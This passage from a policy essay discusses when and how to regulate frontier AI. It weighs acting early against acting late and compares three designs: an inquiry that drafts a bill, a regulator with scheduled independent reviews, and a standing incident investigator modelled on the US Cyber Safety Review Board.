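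Rules written early can fall behind the technology they govern. New Zealand kept its strict rules on genetically modified organisms for two decades while the science advanced. The European Commission's first draft of the *AI Act*, from April 2021, classified AI systems by their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release. If they had passed the first draft quickly, the Act would not have covered most of what now worries people about frontier models.

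But Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to wait. Companies organise their work around the absence of rules too, and in five years they will have more money and more customers to help them oppose new ones. Australia's earlier policy, described in the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, was to update the law as harms emerged. This avoids rules for problems that never arise, but it also left the government depending on OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

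The timing of a rule should depend on the consequences of getting it wrong more than on a general preference for acting early or late. A pointless reporting duty wastes some staff time until parliament repeals it, while a pointless ban could hold back useful medical research for years. Having no rule on open-weight releases could allow permanent damage. Governments should therefore be quick to impose duties that they can easily withdraw and to stop companies from doing things that nobody can undo. They have more reason to wait before imposing expensive, detailed requirements on ordinary uses.

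A law can also be worded so that its requirements can change without a new Act. The Australian review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company if a model it developed caused harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. What counts as reasonable could change as safety methods improved. Companies would be less certain what the law required, and the first few prosecutions would probably be slow and expensive.

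### Three hybrid designs

#### A review that ends in draft legislation

The commissioners deliver a bill along with their report, as the US National Security Commission on AI did with many of its proposals. Drafting also tests the ideas, because a vague recommendation is hard to turn into a clause. When South Australia announced its commission, legal experts said its design would determine whether it produced practical rules or only general observations (Mitchell, 2026, *South Australia launches AI royal commission amid caution*). Requiring it to draft a bill would push it towards practical rules.

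The main weakness is that nobody has to introduce the bill. In 1989 the Law Commission of England and Wales published a complete draft criminal code, which Parliament has never enacted. A government that intends to act should promise in the terms of reference to introduce the draft by a set date, or to publish its own version and explain the differences. It should also lend the inquiry experienced drafters, because nine months is too short to train any.

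#### A regulator with dated independent reviews

Parliament could create the regulator first and require an independent review of it every two or three years. This would address much of the worry about early mistakes. Australia's joint parliamentary committee proposed something similar in October, according to Xinhua, when it called for an ongoing inquiry to conduct rapid reviews of new regulation as required.

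The main weakness is that the government decides what to do with the reviewer's report, as with any other inquiry. Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* required an independent review within three years of the law taking effect. The reviewer, Delia Rickard, reported in October 2024 and recommended that online platforms have a legal duty of care towards their users. The following month, the government announced that it would create one. Two years later, the Senate's committee on environment and communications law was still reporting on the bill, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*.

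That pace would be far too slow for frontier AI. The founding law should let the regulator change its own codes and thresholds in response to a review, with a deadline of perhaps six months, so that only changes to its basic powers have to wait for parliament.

#### A standing investigator

A permanent body keeps a small staff and opens a short inquiry whenever something serious goes wrong, much as air accident investigators do. It doesn't need to recruit a team or negotiate terms of reference each time. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security created a body like this for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board spent about eight months investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American officials' Microsoft email accounts, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

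An investigator's main weakness is that it can start only after an incident, and only if it hears about one. It is no help against a first disaster that is also the worst, and it would not have heard about the Medicare breach for nearly three months. It therefore needs a law that makes companies report incidents promptly, including near misses.

The investigator also needs protection from ministers. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no founding statute, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. The law should also let the investigator publish its own reports and remove only the details that would cause serious harm. Information Age reported that when Albanese announced the Australian regulator, his government released the Medicare review's recommendations but at first held back the full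 report, and that he suggested national security was the reason.
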